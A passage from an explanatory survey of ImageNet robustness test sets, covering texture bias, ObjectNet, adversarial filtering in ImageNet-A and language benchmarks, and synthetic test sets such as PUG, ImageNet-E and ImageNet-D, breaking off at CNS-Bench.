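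The ImageNet-R paper describes only human filtering of the images. According to TensorFlow's catalogue, the team kept only images that ResNet-50 models misclassify, but this is almost certainly a mix-up with ImageNet-A, which Hendrycks and colleagues did make that way. ResNet-50 classifies 36.1% of the ImageNet-R images correctly, which would be very unlikely if the team had removed the images it got right. The team's reasons for leaving out the other 800 classes do not involve a model either.

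ResNet-50's accuracy is 56 points lower on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet images of the same classes. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K, a larger ImageNet collection with about ten times as many labelled images, barely changed this gap and raised accuracy on renditions by about one point, to 37.2%. A deeper network, ResNet-152, reached 41.3%. Pretraining on a billion Instagram images helped far more, but Instagram also contains renditions.

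### Texture and shape

A pencil drawing of an elephant shows its outline but not its grey, wrinkled skin. Hendrycks and his co-authors cite a 1988 study in which people recognised scenes in line drawings as quickly and accurately as in photographs, but neural networks have trouble with drawings. The usual explanation is texture bias, meaning that networks rely more on surface patterns such as fur and skin than on the object's shape.

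The main evidence is the cue-conflict experiment in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018). CNNs, or convolutional neural networks, process an image by sliding small filters across it. The experiment used 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, car and bottle, and 48 pictures of textures. The team chose only pictures that all four tested networks classified correctly. A style-transfer program, which repaints one picture with the surface pattern of another, then combined the objects and textures into 1,280 images, including a cat with elephant skin.

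People saw each image for 0.3 seconds and then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of the 16 categories. The instructions told them that there was no right or wrong answer. With $n_s$ for the number of answers that match the shape and $n_t$ for the number that match the texture, the shape bias is

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}$$

| Observer | Shape answers (%) | Texture answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
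| People | 95.9 | 4.1 |
| AlexNet | 42.9 | 57.1 |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2 | 68.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1 | 77.9 |
| VGG-16 | 17.2 | 82.8 |

The shape bias formula leaves out every answer that matches neither cue. If a network gives the shape on 20 images out of 100, the texture on 30 and something else on 50, its shape bias is 40%, the same as for a network that gives the shape on 40 and the texture on 60. This matters because Geirhos and colleagues say that a substantial share of the images seemed hard for both people and networks.

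Geirhos and his co-authors also found evidence of where the bias comes from. BagNet-9, a network that can use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels and cannot learn how distant patches relate, still has the right ImageNet class among its top five guesses 70.0% of the time, compared with 92.9% for ResNet-50. A network can therefore do fairly well on ImageNet using only small local patterns. To prevent this, they repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. On this Stylized-ImageNet, BagNet-9's top-five accuracy fell to 10.0%, even after training on it.

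A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% for the standard network. Its top-1 accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was lower, at 60.2% compared with 76.1%. Training on both kinds of picture and then fine-tuning on the ordinary ones raised accuracy to 76.7%. The preference for texture therefore comes at least partly from the training images and is not an inevitable result of the network's design.

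### Do sketches and renditions measure texture bias?

Low accuracy on sketches does not by itself show texture bias. Geirhos and his co-authors point out that networks do badly on outline drawings partly because the drawings look unlike anything in training. They therefore made the cue-conflict images, which keep more of the statistics of natural photographs. ImageNet-Sketch has the same confound as the outline drawings.

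Disrupting texture in training improves accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch. *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions* (2020) compared versions of AlexNet and found that a plain version reached 10.3%, while one trained on Stylized-ImageNet reached 17.6%. Some of that gain may come from pretraining, because only the stylised version began from an already trained network. A version trained from scratch with random convolutions, which scramble local texture but roughly preserve shape, reached 18.1%. An early list of scores in the *ImageNet Sketch* repository includes a ResNet-50 with texture-reducing augmentation at 30.9%. All these scores remain far below what the same networks achieve on photographs.

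The evidence from ImageNet-R is similar. Training ResNet-50 on pictures repainted in the style of artworks cut its error on renditions from 63.9% to 58.5% and raised its error on photographs by one point. Hendrycks and his co-authors take this as support for the texture explanation. But ResNet-152, a larger network, has an error of 58.7% without training on repainted pictures, which is about the same improvement. They suggest that larger networks may themselves be less texture-biased, but the ImageNet-R scores alone cannot confirm this.

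*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) argues that cue-conflict images do not separate shape from texture cleanly. The texture pictures for man-made objects can contain shapes, such as a "bottle texture" made of many small bottles side by side, so a network that answers "bottle" may be responding to the bottles' shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) removed the conflicting texture from the background but left it on the object. Shape-bias scores rose by about as much as they do after training on stylised images, although the shapes had not changed. Part of a network's apparent texture bias therefore depends on how much of the picture the texture fills.

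Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, avoided the conflict by suppressing shape, texture or colour one at a time and measuring how much the performance of people and networks dropped. They found that CNNs rely mainly on local shape, the form of small parts of an object, and that newer designs and training methods reduce this reliance considerably. Networks depended more on colour in medical imaging and more on texture in remote sensing.

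Local shape fits some of AlexNet's mistakes on sketches better than texture does. A stethoscope's curved tube resembles a hook, and a tricycle's frame resembles a safety pin, while only the hound and the mop share a surface pattern. The safest reading is that ImageNet-trained CNNs depend heavily on small-scale cues of some kind. Sketches and renditions disturb those cues, but researchers cannot determine which cue failed from a score on either set.

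### ObjectNet: photographs taken to order

Barbu and colleagues wanted the pictures in ObjectNet to have backgrounds, object positions and camera angles that reveal almost nothing about the class. Photographs on the web do not meet this condition, so the team paid people to take new ones.

ObjectNet started from a list of 420 common household objects. Dropping those that were hard to move, unsafe to handle, too rare or confusing to describe left 313 classes. Each worker chose an object they owned from ten suggestions, and the app favoured classes with few photographs. The worker's phone then showed a box with labelled faces, such as the front and top of a chair, turning into the required position. The worker took the object to a given room (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), turned it to match the box and photographed it from above, from the side or at 45 degrees. There were 50 possible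 rotations, and workers could match them to within about 20 degrees. Workers saw no example pictures, except for forks and spoons, because an example might have led them to choose an object that looked like it.

The 5,982 workers sent in 95,824 photographs, and the team kept 50,000. In 23% of the submissions, workers who didn't have the object photographed a screen instead. The team removed these photographs partly because models classified them very easily. Another 20% came from workplaces where many workers shared the same background. The licence forbids training any model on ObjectNet, and every picture has a one-pixel red border so that researchers can trace copies that end up in training data.

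Barbu and his co-authors tested six networks released between 2012 and 2018 on the 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet. Each network's accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet images of the same classes. ResNet-152 reached 29%. It classified plungers, safety pins and drills with 60% to 80% accuracy, but French presses, pitchers and plates with less than 5%.

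To measure how much ObjectNet's controls contributed, the team compared accuracy under the best and worst settings of each one. The gap was 15 points for background, 20 for rotation and 15 for viewpoint. The team reported that accuracy mostly returned to ImageNet levels with only the favourable settings. These results probably overstate the effect, because the team ranked the settings separately for each class before averaging, so some setting always comes out best, even if only by chance. A shared class has about 164 photographs, or 41 per background room. With so few, the best and worst of four equally difficult rooms could easily differ by ten points.

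A second experiment fits their explanation better. As a one-time exception to their own licence, Barbu and his co-authors retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on some ObjectNet photographs. Accuracy on the shared classes rose from 29% to 39% with 8 images per class, and reached only 50% with 64. On eleven other datasets, 8 images per class had typically added about 37 points. If the difficulty came mainly from something simple, such as the look of phone photographs, a few examples should have helped more. However, the experiment retrained only the last layer, so it does not show what training the whole network on such photographs could achieve.

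### Borji's objection

Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, objected that ObjectNet mixes two tasks. ImageNet photographs often show one object close up, whereas ObjectNet photographs show a room with other things in it, so a classifier that gives one label for the whole scene may name the wrong object. To correct for this, Borji drew a box around the labelled object in every photograph from the classes shared with ImageNet and ran six networks on only the boxed regions.

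Accuracy on the boxes was 20 to 30 points higher than on whole photographs. For bananas, it rose from 26.9% to 70.3%. But Borji's scores on whole photographs were lower than those of Barbu and his co-authors, whose code was not available, so part of this gain reflects a weaker starting point. Compared with the published scores, the boxes recovered 10 to 15 points of the original 40 to 45 point drop, leaving a drop of 25 to 35 points. In a more generous estimate, Borji added a gain of 30 points to the published scores, which would still leave a drop of at least 15. That estimate assumes the boxes would help the original code as much as they helped Borji's, which nobody had tested.

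Borji's comparison somewhat favors ObjectNet, because it sets scores on boxed ObjectNet pictures against published scores on whole ImageNet pictures, some of which also contain several objects. Cropping the ImageNet pictures to boxes would presumably raise those scores too, making the remaining drop larger. Cropping also both removes clutter and enlarges the object in the network's input, and Borji's experiment does not separate the two effects.

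The objection about labels has less support. Borji found some wrong labels, including on pictures of a pillow, a skirt and a tray, and many pairs of classes that people would confuse, such as padlock and combination lock or envelope and letter. Some objects were very hard to recognise, and a container of pet food was recognisable only from the writing on it. Borji did not count the errors or correct the scores for them. Barbu and his co-authors had every picture checked by hand, but they told the checkers to be permissive to avoid keeping only the easy pictures, and this would let some errors through.

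Wrong or confusing labels are unlikely to explain most of the drop. Wrong labels on a few percent of images can lower accuracy by only a few points. Confusion between similar classes should matter much less under top-5 scoring, but top-5 accuracy also dropped by 40 to 45 points. This result suggests that clutter doesn't explain the whole drop either, since a model can use its five guesses to name several objects in the room.

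Borji also questioned the human score of about 95%, because the annotators had to say which objects were present in a scene, which is easier than naming one isolated object. The score supports the claim that people can find the objects in the photographs, but it cannot be fairly compared with the networks' top-1 scores.

### Is each set one shift?

People often describe these sets as a "sketch shift", a "rendition shift" or a "viewpoint shift". The table compares the change each team intended with the other changes that came with it.

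| Test set | Intended change | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white drawings in place of photographs | No colour, often a blank background, images from one search engine, flipped and rotated copies, a faulty class |
| ImageNet-R | Renditions in many styles | Fewer classes, mostly Flickr images, different materials and backgrounds, a mix of styles that can vary by class |
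| ObjectNet | Random background, rotation and viewpoint | Phone cameras, indoor light, more clutter, smaller objects, hands that cover part of the object, only household items |

ImageNet-R defines "rendition" loosely enough to include a photograph of a plush panda. The toy has fur, though not a panda's fur, and its proportions are wrong, with a head that may be half the size of its body. It may also sit on a bed instead of among bamboo. A sketch of a panda can have the right proportions but lacks the fur. A network that relied entirely on texture might therefore do well on the toy and badly on the sketch, yet both images count equally towards its ImageNet-R score.

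A tattoo of a panda may have an accurate outline, but it is drawn in ink on a curved arm, with skin around and between the lines. If a network misclassifies it, the cause could be the missing fur, the colour of the skin or the arm in the picture. ImageNet-R has no photograph of the same tattoo with only one of these changed, so its results can't isolate the cause.

The plush panda also may not fit the definition of distribution shift, which requires the correct labels to stay the same. ImageNet has a class for teddy bears, so an annotator working on the original dataset might have labelled the toy "teddy bear", while ImageNet-R counts it as a panda. The change is then partly in the labelling rules, and a network that answers "teddy bear" has made a reasonable choice under the rules it learned.

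To separate the effects of mixed changes, Hendrycks and his co-authors introduced StreetView StoreFronts in the same paper. It consists of Google Street View pictures of shop fronts, classified into 20 business types, and allowed them to vary one recorded property at a time. ResNet-50's error was 27.2% on shop fronts like those in its training set, which came from the United States, Mexico and Canada. It was 28.6% with an older camera and 27.7% with pictures from 2017, but 56.7% with pictures from France. Location therefore mattered and the camera hardly did, while ImageNet-R cannot be used to separate these effects. The French pictures still combine differences in buildings and shop design, and none of the augmentation methods the researchers tried changed the error on these pictures much.

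## ImageNet-A: keeping only the images a model gets wrong

Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-A by downloading ordinary photographs in bulk, running ResNet-50 on them and keeping only those it got wrong, a method called adversarial filtering. For ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet, researchers instead chose a kind of picture first and tested models on it afterwards. Adversarial filtering guarantees that ResNet-50 scores close to zero on ImageNet-A, so the set is informative only about other models, and researchers disagree about what those models' scores mean.

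### The filter, step by step

The team first chose 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes so that confusing any two would be a serious mistake, such as taking a Persian cat for a candle. They avoided classes that overlap (honeycomb and bee house), often form the background (valley) or have changed in appearance since 2012 (iPod). They then built the set in four steps. The counts below are for the dragonfly class.

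1. **Download.** The team collected pictures with user-supplied labels from sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist, where people upload photographs of wildlife. This gave 81,413 dragonfly pictures.
2. **Remove what ResNet-50 gets right.** Two versions of ResNet-50 classified ten crops of each picture. The team deleted a picture if any crop produced the right answer, or if either network gave the right class more than 15% confidence. This left 8,925 pictures.
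3. **Thin out repeated mistakes.** Some confusions, such as Persian cat with lynx, were very common, so the team kept at most 15 pictures of each. This left 1,452 pictures.
4. **Check by hand.** Graduate students who had memorised the class list picked clear pictures that showed only one class. They chose 80.

About one in a thousand dragonfly pictures remained after all four steps. ImageNet-A has 7,500 pictures. The ImageNet test set was too small to use as the source, because the filter would have left some classes with no pictures.

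The 15% rule concerns ResNet-50's confidence in the right class, so a picture stays in whether or not the model is sure of its wrong answer. Later papers do not always describe the rule correctly. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) says the team deleted pictures that ResNet-50 misclassified with low confidence. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026), an audit of models that combine images and text, still uses ImageNet-A and states the rule correctly.

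After looking through tens of thousands of candidates, Hendrycks and his co-authors noticed that networks made certain kinds of mistake repeatedly. They tended to label pictures with a wooden background "nail" and pictures with snow "shovel". Predictions for one swimming alligator changed between cliff, lynx and fox squirrel, depending on the video frame.

### Photographs that nobody altered

An "adversarial example" is usually a picture that an attacker has altered slightly to make a particular model fail. The photographs in ImageNet-A are unaltered but were selected because a model got them wrong, so Hendrycks and his co-authors call them natural adversarial examples.

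Adversarial training, which uses altered pictures to make a network less sensitive to small pixel changes, did not help on ImageNet-A. A new ResNet-50 that the team trained from scratch reached 2.17% accuracy, while a ResNet-50 with adversarial training reached only 1.68%.

### ImageNet-O

Hendrycks and his co-authors built ImageNet-O in a similar way to test models on images from unknown classes. They took the larger ImageNet catalogue, removed everything in the 1,000 standard classes and ran ResNet-50 on the rest. They kept images that it confidently assigned to one of the 1,000 classes, then selected 2,000 clear ones by hand.

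The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a model's low confidence picks out the unknown pictures. Guessing gives 16.67%, because the test mixes 2,000 unknown pictures with 10,000 validation pictures. The new ResNet-50 scored 16.2%, no better than guessing, and the best model the team tested scored 24.8%.

### The bend at ResNet-50

Taori and colleagues plotted the ImageNet-A accuracy of their 204 models against accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures of the same 200 classes. The trend bends sharply at ResNet-50. Models with lower ordinary accuracy than ResNet-50 score near chance, which is 0.5% with 200 classes. Above ResNet-50, each extra percentage point of ordinary accuracy comes with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. On unfiltered sets such as ImageNetV2, the initial accuracy drop is smaller, but later models close the gap slowly. Taori and colleagues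 conclude that adversarial filtering does not necessarily produce harder distribution shifts.

A simple calculation accounts for a slope of about that size. Suppose ResNet-50 gets 90% of ordinary pictures right, and a later model corrects a fifth of its mistakes without making new ones. The later model gains 2 points on ordinary pictures. Every picture in ImageNet-A is a ResNet-50 mistake, so correcting a fifth of them adds 20 points there. The later model corrects the same share of mistakes on both sets, but gains ten times as many points on ImageNet-A.

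The flat part of the line arises because weaker networks of a similar design rarely classify correctly the images that ResNet-50 gets wrong, so they score near the bottom whatever their ordinary accuracy.

### Why similar models suffer most

On a filtered set, a model's score depends on how many of its mistakes it shares with the filter. If $f$ is the filtering model and $g$ is another model, the accuracy of $g$ on the filtered set is

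$$P(g \text{ right} \mid f \text{ wrong}) = 1 - \frac{P(f \text{ and } g \text{ both wrong})}{P(f \text{ wrong})}$$

Suppose model A, the filter, classifies 800 of 1,000 candidate photographs correctly. The other 200 become the test set. The table compares A with three invented models.

| Model | Right on all 1,000 | Mistakes shared with A | Right on the 200 kept | Filtered score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
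| A, the filter | 800 | 200 | 0 | 0% |
| B, a near-copy of A | 800 | 180 | 20 | 10% |
| C, an improved version of A | 850 | 140 | 60 | 30% |
| D, a model unrelated to A | 800 | 40 | 160 | 80% |

A, B and D are equally accurate on the full collection, but their scores on the filtered set range from 0% to 80%. C is the most accurate model on the full collection, yet it scores 50 points below D on the filtered set. If the researchers had filtered with D instead, A would score 80% and D 0%.

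In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) object that a new model can top the leaderboard of a filtered language test by making different mistakes from the filter, even if it makes just as many. A developer could do this deliberately, for instance by avoiding all of the filter's training data. Filtering can also remove examples that test skills the filter already has, so the test would not penalise a new model that lacks them. Bowman and Dahl conclude that collecting a model's failures is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark.

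### Swag: a filtered test that fell in two months

The name "adversarial filtering" comes from *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018), which introduced a language test of 113,000 questions. Each question gives the start of a video caption, such as one about a woman sitting down at a piano, and asks which of four endings comes next. A language model wrote up to 1,023 wrong endings per question. The team then repeatedly trained simple classifiers to spot wrong endings from their style alone, and replaced the endings that were easy to spot with harder ones. The classifiers' accuracy fell from about 60% to nearly chance.

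The best model that Zellers and his co-authors tested on the finished questions got 59.2% right, while a human expert got 85%. Taori and colleagues point out that Google's language model BERT reached 86% two months later. They see the same pattern in ImageNet-A and suggest that a filtered test may be hard only for the kinds of models that existed when its makers built it.

BERT was also a much better language model than its predecessors, so its score alone does not show that Swag was easy. Zellers and his co-authors had warned that subtle cues probably remained, because their filter used only stylistic features, and had suggested filtering again with better models. *HellaSwag* (2019), Swag's successor, compared filters ranging from the original style classifiers to BERT.

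### AFLite and the fairness of filtered tests

AFLite is a more general filter, which Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) analysed in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*. It removes the examples that are easiest to predict, whereas the ImageNet-A filter keeps only outright failures. A strong network first turns every example into a list of features. The program then splits the data at random many times. Each time it trains a simple classifier on one part and predicts the labels of the other. An example's predictability score is the share of correct predictions it received:

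$$\tilde{p}(i) = \frac{\text{number of correct predictions for } i}{\text{number of predictions for } i}$$

The program deletes the most predictable examples and repeats this on the rest until too few predictable examples are left or the set reaches a chosen size.

Le Bras and his co-authors applied AFLite to ImageNet with features from EfficientNet-B7, a convolutional network, and kept 40% of the data. They trained and tested several networks on the filtered images. EfficientNet-B7's accuracy fell from 84.4% to 63.5%, and ResNet-50's fell from 79.2% to 50.1%. Training on a random 40% of ImageNet lowers EfficientNet-B7's accuracy by only about 6 points, so the smaller training set doesn't explain most of its drop.

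The network that supplied the features was still the best of those tested, and it lost less accuracy than ResNet-50. Filtering therefore does not always hurt models from the filter network's own family most. AFLite's milder rule may be the reason, since it uses simple classifiers on the network's features and does not delete everything the full network gets right.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) examined the fairness question in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They used each of 18 language models in turn as the AFLite filter on four language tests, and ranked all 18 on every filtered version. When the filter and the tested model came from the same pretrained model, the tested model usually fell several places in the ranking and never rose. The only ones that did not fall were the weakest models, which were already at the bottom.

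The choice of filter also changed the order of the other models. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. With the strongest filter, none scored above 45%, and guessing gives about 33%. When scores are that close, a few questions can decide the ranking.

Stronger filters also left more questions on which the human annotators had disagreed. Some of these may be hard and others ambiguous or mislabelled, and an accuracy score doesn't distinguish between these cases. Le Bras and colleagues saw a similar effect on a related test, where human accuracy fell from 88.1% to 77.8% after filtering. The hand check in ImageNet-A should limit this problem, and the ImageNet-A paper's estimate of 90% human accuracy suggests that it did.

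Phang and his co-authors still found that filtering made the tests harder for nearly every model, so they do not reject the method. They advise evaluators to test a wide range of models and never to measure a set's difficulty with the model that filtered it.

### The case for shared failures

Hendrycks and his co-authors reply that the networks they tested share weaknesses. The figures below are the networks' accuracies on ImageNet-A, in percent. The same kinds of network usually reach 90% or more on ordinary pictures of these classes.

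| Network | ImageNet-A accuracy |
|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.8 |
| VGG-19 | 2.1 |
| ResNet-50, newly trained | 2.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 6.1 |
| ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet-21K | 11.4 |
| Res2Net-152 | 22.4 |
| DeiT-base, a vision transformer | 28.2 |

If a model's mistakes were unrelated to ResNet-50's, it would score as well on the filtered pictures as on the whole collection, as the invented model D does. The filter deleted 89% of the downloaded dragonfly pictures, so ResNet-50 could handle most of them. DeiT-base works differently from ResNet-50 and has no convolutional layers, but it still gets fewer than a third of the ImageNet-A pictures right. Its mistakes must therefore overlap heavily with ResNet-50's.

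But the overlap is far from complete. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021), a thesis that presents the same two test sets, says that filtered pictures "transfer" to unseen models if those models do not score significantly better on average than the model used as the filter. By that standard, the pictures transfer to AlexNet and VGG-19, but only partly to DeiT-base. A large CLIP model reached 71% accuracy in later tests.

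The models' shared weakness on ImageNet-A comes partly from how the pictures are framed. Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) found in *ImageNet-Hard* that enlarging each picture and cropping it to the centre raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A from about 0.1% to 14.6%. The same change raised a plain vision transformer's accuracy to 24.7%, about the same as that of a transformer trained specially for robustness. Objects in ImageNet-A tend to sit near the centre of cluttered scenes. A model can therefore score much higher by handling small objects in clutter better, without getting better at recognising objects that look unusual.

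An ImageNet-A score is best read as the share of ResNet-50's serious mistakes that a model avoids. Other networks of the time made many of the same mistakes, so a near-zero score revealed a real weakness. A high score is harder to interpret, because a model can get one by being better than ResNet-50 or just by making different mistakes.

### ImageNet-Hard

Taesiri and his co-authors built ImageNet-Hard to remove the framing problem and to use a stronger filter. They took pictures from the ImageNet validation set and six robustness test sets, including ImageNet-A, and produced 324 versions of each by zooming and cropping. They kept a picture only if a large CLIP model misclassified every version. Of the 13,925 pictures left, they deleted 295 that were plainly unusable, 2,280 whose labels failed a human check, and 370 from classes that are hard to tell apart, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses".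 The final set has 10,980 pictures and covers all 1,000 classes.

The filter's effect is clear from the results. The CLIP model scores 1.86%, and a version that takes larger images scores 2.02%. AlexNet scores 7.34%, although it is far less accurate than CLIP on ordinary ImageNet pictures, and ResNet-50 scores 14.74%. The set is also hard for models unrelated to the filter. The best model tested, an EfficientNet that takes 800 by 800 pixel images, scored 39.0%, compared with 88.4% on ImageNet. The team estimates that 14.7% of the labels are still wrong or doubtful, so even a perfect classifier would probably score well below 100%.

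ImageNet-Hard improved the framing and the labels, but it replaced a bias against ResNet-50 with a bias against CLIP. Filtering with several unrelated models, and keeping only the images that they all misclassify, would reduce the penalty on any single model. Some makers of computer-generated test images filter this way.

### Successors to ImageNet-O

ImageNet-O has the same bias. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, tested 525 classifiers on it, and ResNet-50 did worst. They propose building a separate test for each model. They measure the model's confidence on 150 sample pictures from each unknown class, sort the classes by that confidence and form groups of 1,000 classes at 11 levels of difficulty. They then test the model on other pictures from the same classes. This treats models equally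 because each is tested on classes that are hard for it in particular, but different models may be tested on different pictures.

Other researchers have stopped using a model to filter images. *In or Out?* (2023) found that popular tests of unknown classes contain objects from ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so a model could be penalised for recognising an object correctly. The paper introduces NINCO as a replacement, with 5,879 pictures that people checked one by one for such objects. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) argues that because NINCO's pictures come from outside the ImageNet collection process, a model might detect the change of source instead of the unknown class. It instead draws its candidates from ImageNet's validation set, using 2,597 pictures that an earlier relabelling project could not assign to any of the 1,000 classes.

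## Test sets made with 3D rendering and diffusion models

Nearly 6,000 workers took the photos for ObjectNet, and these still differ from ImageNet's in several ways at once. Generated pictures avoid both problems, because a program can put the same mug on a beach and then in a kitchen, change nothing else, and repeat this for thousands of objects. Researchers mainly use two techniques to make them. Rendering software computes a picture from a 3D model of a scene, as a video game does. A diffusion model, usually guided by a text prompt, starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture is left.

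Rendering gives exact control over the image, but someone has to build or buy a 3D model of every object. Diffusion models can generate almost anything on request, but *PUG* (2023), a paper from Meta, notes that they may ignore part of the prompt.

### PUG: ImageNet and unusual viewpoints

The Meta team made PUG: ImageNet with Unreal Engine, software for building video games. It contains 88,328 pictures of 724 3D models from 151 ImageNet classes. The team changed one factor at a time: the background, the object's size, its texture, its orientation, the camera angle or the colour of the light. The object stood in an opera house for the lighting test and on a plain salt flat for every other test except the background one. The table gives top-1 accuracy in percent for three of the classifiers. Swin is a vision transformer.

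| Test | ResNet-50 | Swin | CLIP ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 81.5 | 83.6 | 72.8 |
| Object turned around its vertical axis | 38.0 | 56.9 | 51.8 |
| Object tipped forward or back | 23.6 | 35.3 | 29.0 |
| Object rolled sideways | 22.9 | 34.2 | 26.4 |
| Size | 35.7 | 52.9 | 50.6 |
| Texture | 27.0 | 40.1 | 41.1 |
| Background | 29.5 | 42.0 | 33.0 |
| Light colour | 13.6 | 19.1 | 4.3 |

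Tipping or rolling an object lowers accuracy much more than turning it, probably because photographs rarely show a refrigerator on its side. Earlier researchers had also rendered objects such as buses in odd poses, but their pictures looked less realistic.

The table has no row for rendered objects in their default state, so it doesn't show how much accuracy the models lose just because the pictures are rendered. That loss may be large, since ResNet-50 is 43 points below its validation accuracy even when only the object's rotation changes. The team checked whether ResNet-101 recognised each class at least once. It did for all but three classes (submarine, shirt and loupe), and the team took this to mean that the changed factors caused most of the other failures. This test is weak because a class can pass with very low accuracy, as locomotives did with 0.31%, or about one picture in 320. According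 to the dataset's documentation, the quality of the 3D models also varies a lot.

### 3D Common Corruptions

The programs behind ImageNet-C treat a photograph as a flat surface, but real fog hides distant things more than near ones. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, use the distance of each point from the camera. Their fog follows

$$I(x) = R(x)\,t(x) + A\,(1 - t(x)), \qquad t(x) = e^{-\beta d(x)}$$

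where $R(x)$ is the clean colour at pixel $x$, $A$ the colour of the lit fog, $d(x)$ the distance and $\beta$ the thickness of the fog. For a distant pixel, $t(x)$ is close to zero and almost only fog remains. The same distances let the program blur whatever lies outside the focus, or make near objects smear more than far ones when the camera moves.

The full set has 20 corruptions. Some, such as a new camera angle or an object hidden behind another, need a 3D scan of the scene. ImageNet photographs don't record distances from the camera, so the ImageNet version, ImageNet-3DCC, uses estimates from a neural network, MiDaS.

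To check how realistic their blur was, Kar and his co-authors made two versions of 200 out-of-focus pictures, one with their own program and one with Adobe After Effects, a professional effects tool. A network's errors on the two versions had a correlation of 0.80, though the After Effects pictures are also simulated. In another check, the network's errors on pictures made with estimated distances from the camera and on pictures made with true distances had a correlation of 0.79. The network predicted the orientation of surfaces in both checks, so the results may not carry over to classifiers.

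Classifiers show similar trends on ImageNet-3DCC and ImageNet-C, with some exceptions. For example, ANT, a training method based on noise, beats AugMix on ImageNet-C but ties with it on ImageNet-3DCC.

### ImageNet-E: editing real photographs

A diffusion model can also edit an existing photograph, which keeps the object real. *ImageNet-E* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) started from 4,352 ImageNet photographs, mostly of animals, with each object's outline marked. To change an object's size, position or direction, a program cut the object out, filled the hole, and put the altered object back. A diffusion model then blended the object and background over many denoising steps to hide the seams. To change the background, the program steered the diffusion model toward simpler or more complex patterns. Each photograph was edited in eleven separate ways, giving 47,872 pictures.

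The team also ran a control, in which the diffusion model added noise to a picture and removed it without guidance. The table shows accuracy on the original photographs and the points lost after each change.

| Model | Originals | Control | Simpler background | More complex background | Object fills 5% of picture | Object also moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.7 | 2.0 | 7.3 | 13.4 | 21.3 | 26.5 |
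| ConvNeXt-B | 96.4 | 0.7 | 3.8 | 4.9 | 9.5 | 12.4 |
| CLIP, zero-shot | 80.0 | 4.9 | 11.6 | 15.3 | 25.3 | 28.9 |

Subtracting each model's loss on the control can change which model appears more robust. With complex backgrounds, CLIP loses 15.3 points and ResNet-50 loses 13.4, but after the subtraction CLIP loses 10.4 and ResNet-50 loses 11.4.

Simpler backgrounds also lower accuracy, so background complexity cannot fully explain the drop. Accuracy may also fall because familiar surroundings are missing or because the editing leaves traces. The figures for moved objects include the effect of shrinking, because the team had already shrunk these objects to 5% of the picture. For ResNet-50, moving them adds only about 5 points to the accuracy loss.

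There is some evidence that the weakness holds for real photographs. Training a ResNet-50 with randomly swapped backgrounds raised its accuracy from 77.5% to 79.0% on ImageNet, from 6.5% to 9.4% on ImageNet-A and from 27.5% to 29.4% on ImageNet-Sketch.

### ImageNet-D: unusual combinations that fool four models

Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *ImageNet-D*, generated whole pictures from text.

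1. **Choose the contents.** The team took the 113 classes that ImageNet and ObjectNet share, and combined each with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials.
2. **Generate.** Stable Diffusion, an openly available image generator, drew pictures from prompts such as "A backpack in the wheat field". The class in the prompt became the label.
3. **Keep the failures.** The team kept only pictures that four reference models misclassified: three versions of CLIP and an ordinary ResNet-50.
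4. **Check the labels.** Graduate students reviewed the pictures first. Crowd workers then answered two questions about each picture: whether they could recognise the named object, and whether the object could serve as one. Each batch included pictures with known answers and repeated pictures to catch careless workers. Across 679 workers, agreement was 91%.

The final set has 4,835 pictures, 3,764 of which vary the background. In one of these, CLIP misidentifies a plunger on a badminton court as a tennis racket.

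All 25 models tested scored between 14 and 60 points lower than on ImageNet. ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, fell from 72.1% to 12.0%, and a CLIP model that wasn't used to filter the images fell from 68.0% to 21.9%. The five chat models did best, scoring between 50% and 73%, but they only had to choose between the right answer and one wrong answer, so LLaVA's 49.7% is no better than guessing.

Most of these drops come from the filter. Before step 3, one of the CLIP models in the filter classified about 94% to 96% of the generated pictures correctly, compared with 74.6% on ImageNet, so unusual backgrounds and materials alone caused few errors. Zhang and colleagues also applied the same filter to ordinary ImageNet photographs. The filtered photographs were harder than ImageNet-D, with the CLIP model outside the filter scoring 11.1% on them and 21.9% on ImageNet-D. They conclude that generated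 pictures expose shared failures about as well as photographs do. The comparison also means that the size of the drop is weak evidence of how backgrounds, textures or materials affect accuracy.

### CNS-Bench: shifts of graded strength

Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) built *CNS-Bench*, a test set in which the strength of a change such as snow is adjustable. Real snow ranges from a few flakes to enough to bury a car, while a prompt either mentions snow or doesn't.

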